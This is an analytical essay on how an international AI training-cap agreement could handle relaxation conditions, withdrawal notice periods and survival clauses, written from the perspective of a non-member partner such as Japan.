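Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, is mainly interested in how an AI agreement could end well. He assumes that the agreement has a training cap like the one in the MIRI draft, that its members are China and the NATO countries, and that they comply mostly to protect their reputations because they can't switch off each other's chips. Japan and South Korea would be outside this agreement, much as Japan was in 1987.

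The members would raise the cap when they had met a *relaxation condition*. Finke wants this condition, above all, to track the real danger accurately. Next in importance is leaving governments enough freedom that they don't feel driven to cheat, followed by ease of verification and successful use in earlier treaties. None of the main candidates does well on every count:

- **A fixed date** is easy to verify, but the date may arrive before development is safe. AI companies could also spend the final year preparing to expand.
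- **A period without serious AI incidents** would be weak evidence, since accidents might become more likely once the cap rose. Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident.
- **Progress in preparedness** covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand problems such as cyberattacks and unemployment. It comes closest to measuring the danger, but nobody has agreed on how much progress would be enough.

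Finke proposes to set the cap first and work out the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end.

The preparedness condition could be useful to a partner state. Japan might ask that its power companies pass a test against simulated attacks before the cap rose. Japan is not a member, so it would need a member to put this into the agreement. The five-year limit is more worrying, because a regional protection could lapse if the members failed to agree about something else. Such a protection should therefore have its own, longer term.

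### Whether four months is enough

Finke would also let a member leave early in extraordinary circumstances. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap, and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to resume development in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Helfer reports that periods of 12 or six months are most common.

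This reasoning suits a member that wants to leave, since it could safely wait only about four months. Japan, by contrast, would want as much warning as possible.

The calculation also assumes a fairly high cap, about the level of a current frontier training run in a single American data centre. The MIRI draft's cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, which an outsider could reach without building a data centre of that size. About 320 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could do it in 90 days, and many countries already have that many.

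For Japan, the danger would start to grow once the four months were over. A Chinese data centre with 100,000 chips could then complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI cap, in 29 days:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second) = 2.5 million seconds

Japan would therefore have about five months from the notice until China had a much more capable model, assuming that China didn't start secretly beforehand. It could finish some preparations in that time but not others:

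| Preparation | Rough time needed | Ready in five months? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the power grid's software for weaknesses | Days, with 500 chips | Yes |
| Testing and installing the repairs | Months | Partly |
| Building a data centre for defensive models | 4 to 12 months | Only at record speed |
| Replacing large transformers | Two years or more | No |

Four months is probably enough to activate defences that Japan has already bought and practised using, but it is far too short to start from nothing. The missile treaty's notice period was six months, yet an American launcher reached the region more than five years after the announcement.

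Finke acknowledges that the right notice period would change if construction became faster, or if members could reliably monitor or prevent an outsider's purchases of chips. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. A member might then argue that an outsider's unexpected progress was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But that article covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and this one is easy to foresee.

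### Making it harder to leave

Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. The state would also have to disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it left, or hand them over to an authority that the Council approved. It could still face military action afterwards if it tried to develop superintelligence.

Japan would have little to fear from China's withdrawal if China complied with these terms, but a Chinese government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to destroy its own data centres first. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention some stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences.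 These depend much less on the departing state's goodwill, but the hardware would need to be in place years earlier.

The same rules could also trap a partner. Suppose Japan joined and the United States then left. China would be the only remaining Council member, unless the Council had admitted others, and could amend the agreement alone. To leave too, Japan would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Partners should ask for the right to leave on the same day as a leading power, without first surrendering this hardware.

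### Commitments that survive

A longer notice period for regional terms would let a promise not to attack Japan outlast the training cap. China might give four months' notice before resuming large training runs but still be barred from attacking Japanese hospitals and power grids for another two years. Article 44 lets negotiators arrange this as an exception to the rule that states must leave the whole treaty. Whether China kept the promise would depend on its goodwill, but it might give up very little by doing so. If it was leaving because some other country had caught up, attacking Japanese hospitals wouldn't help it compete.

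*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises a theory that longer notice may also discourage states from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage. Sometimes the notice period outlasts the government that wanted to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020. His successor rejoined after 107 days, but Trump began a second withdrawal in 2025. A state leaving an AI agreement could also use the notice period to prepare in secret.

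**A survival clause** keeps some duties in force after a treaty ends. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for another 10, 15 or 20 years. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but in 2022 a tribunal ordered it to compensate an oil company under the treaty's 20-year clause. A review committee later annulled the award for unrelated reasons. The clause was a serious threat to Italy because companies can take governments to arbitration and try to seize their assets. Japan would have no comparable tribunal if a leading power broke a promise about cyberattacks.

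A survival clause depends heavily on the goodwill of whoever owes the duty, which may not be the state that is leaving. An American promise to help Japan would not require China's goodwill if China left the agreement. If the United States left, the promise would depend on a government that had just abandoned a related commitment, although that government might still want to defend its bases in Japan.

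**An automatic review** would begin when an outsider had enough computing power, before any state had left. The trigger has to be well above the MIRI cap, because a rule covering any outsider able to train a model at 10²⁴ FLOP within 90 days would apply to anyone with 320 H100s. A more sensible threshold would be 32,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Members and affected partners might have to meet within two weeks to decide whether to bring the outsider in, tighten export controls or strengthen their own defences. The review would begin even if a state considering leaving objected, but it could not force that state to stay. Its success would also depend on good information about chips outside the agreement.

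Early delivery depends least on anyone's later goodwill. If the United States promised Japan 500 chips for cyber defence at a rate of 100 a year and left the agreement after two years, Japan would have only 200. If all 500 arrived at the start, Japan could keep using them after that, though they would gradually become outdated. The same applies to spare transformers and trained engineers. Early delivery would also suit Japan because its bargaining power is likely to decline as the United States finds other suppliers.

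Washington would worry that Japan might take the equipment and then enforce the agreement half-heartedly. The two governments could limit how much each had to trust the other at once by exchanging benefits in stages. The first chips would arrive when Japan admitted inspectors to its data centres, and the rest when it admitted them to its chip factories.
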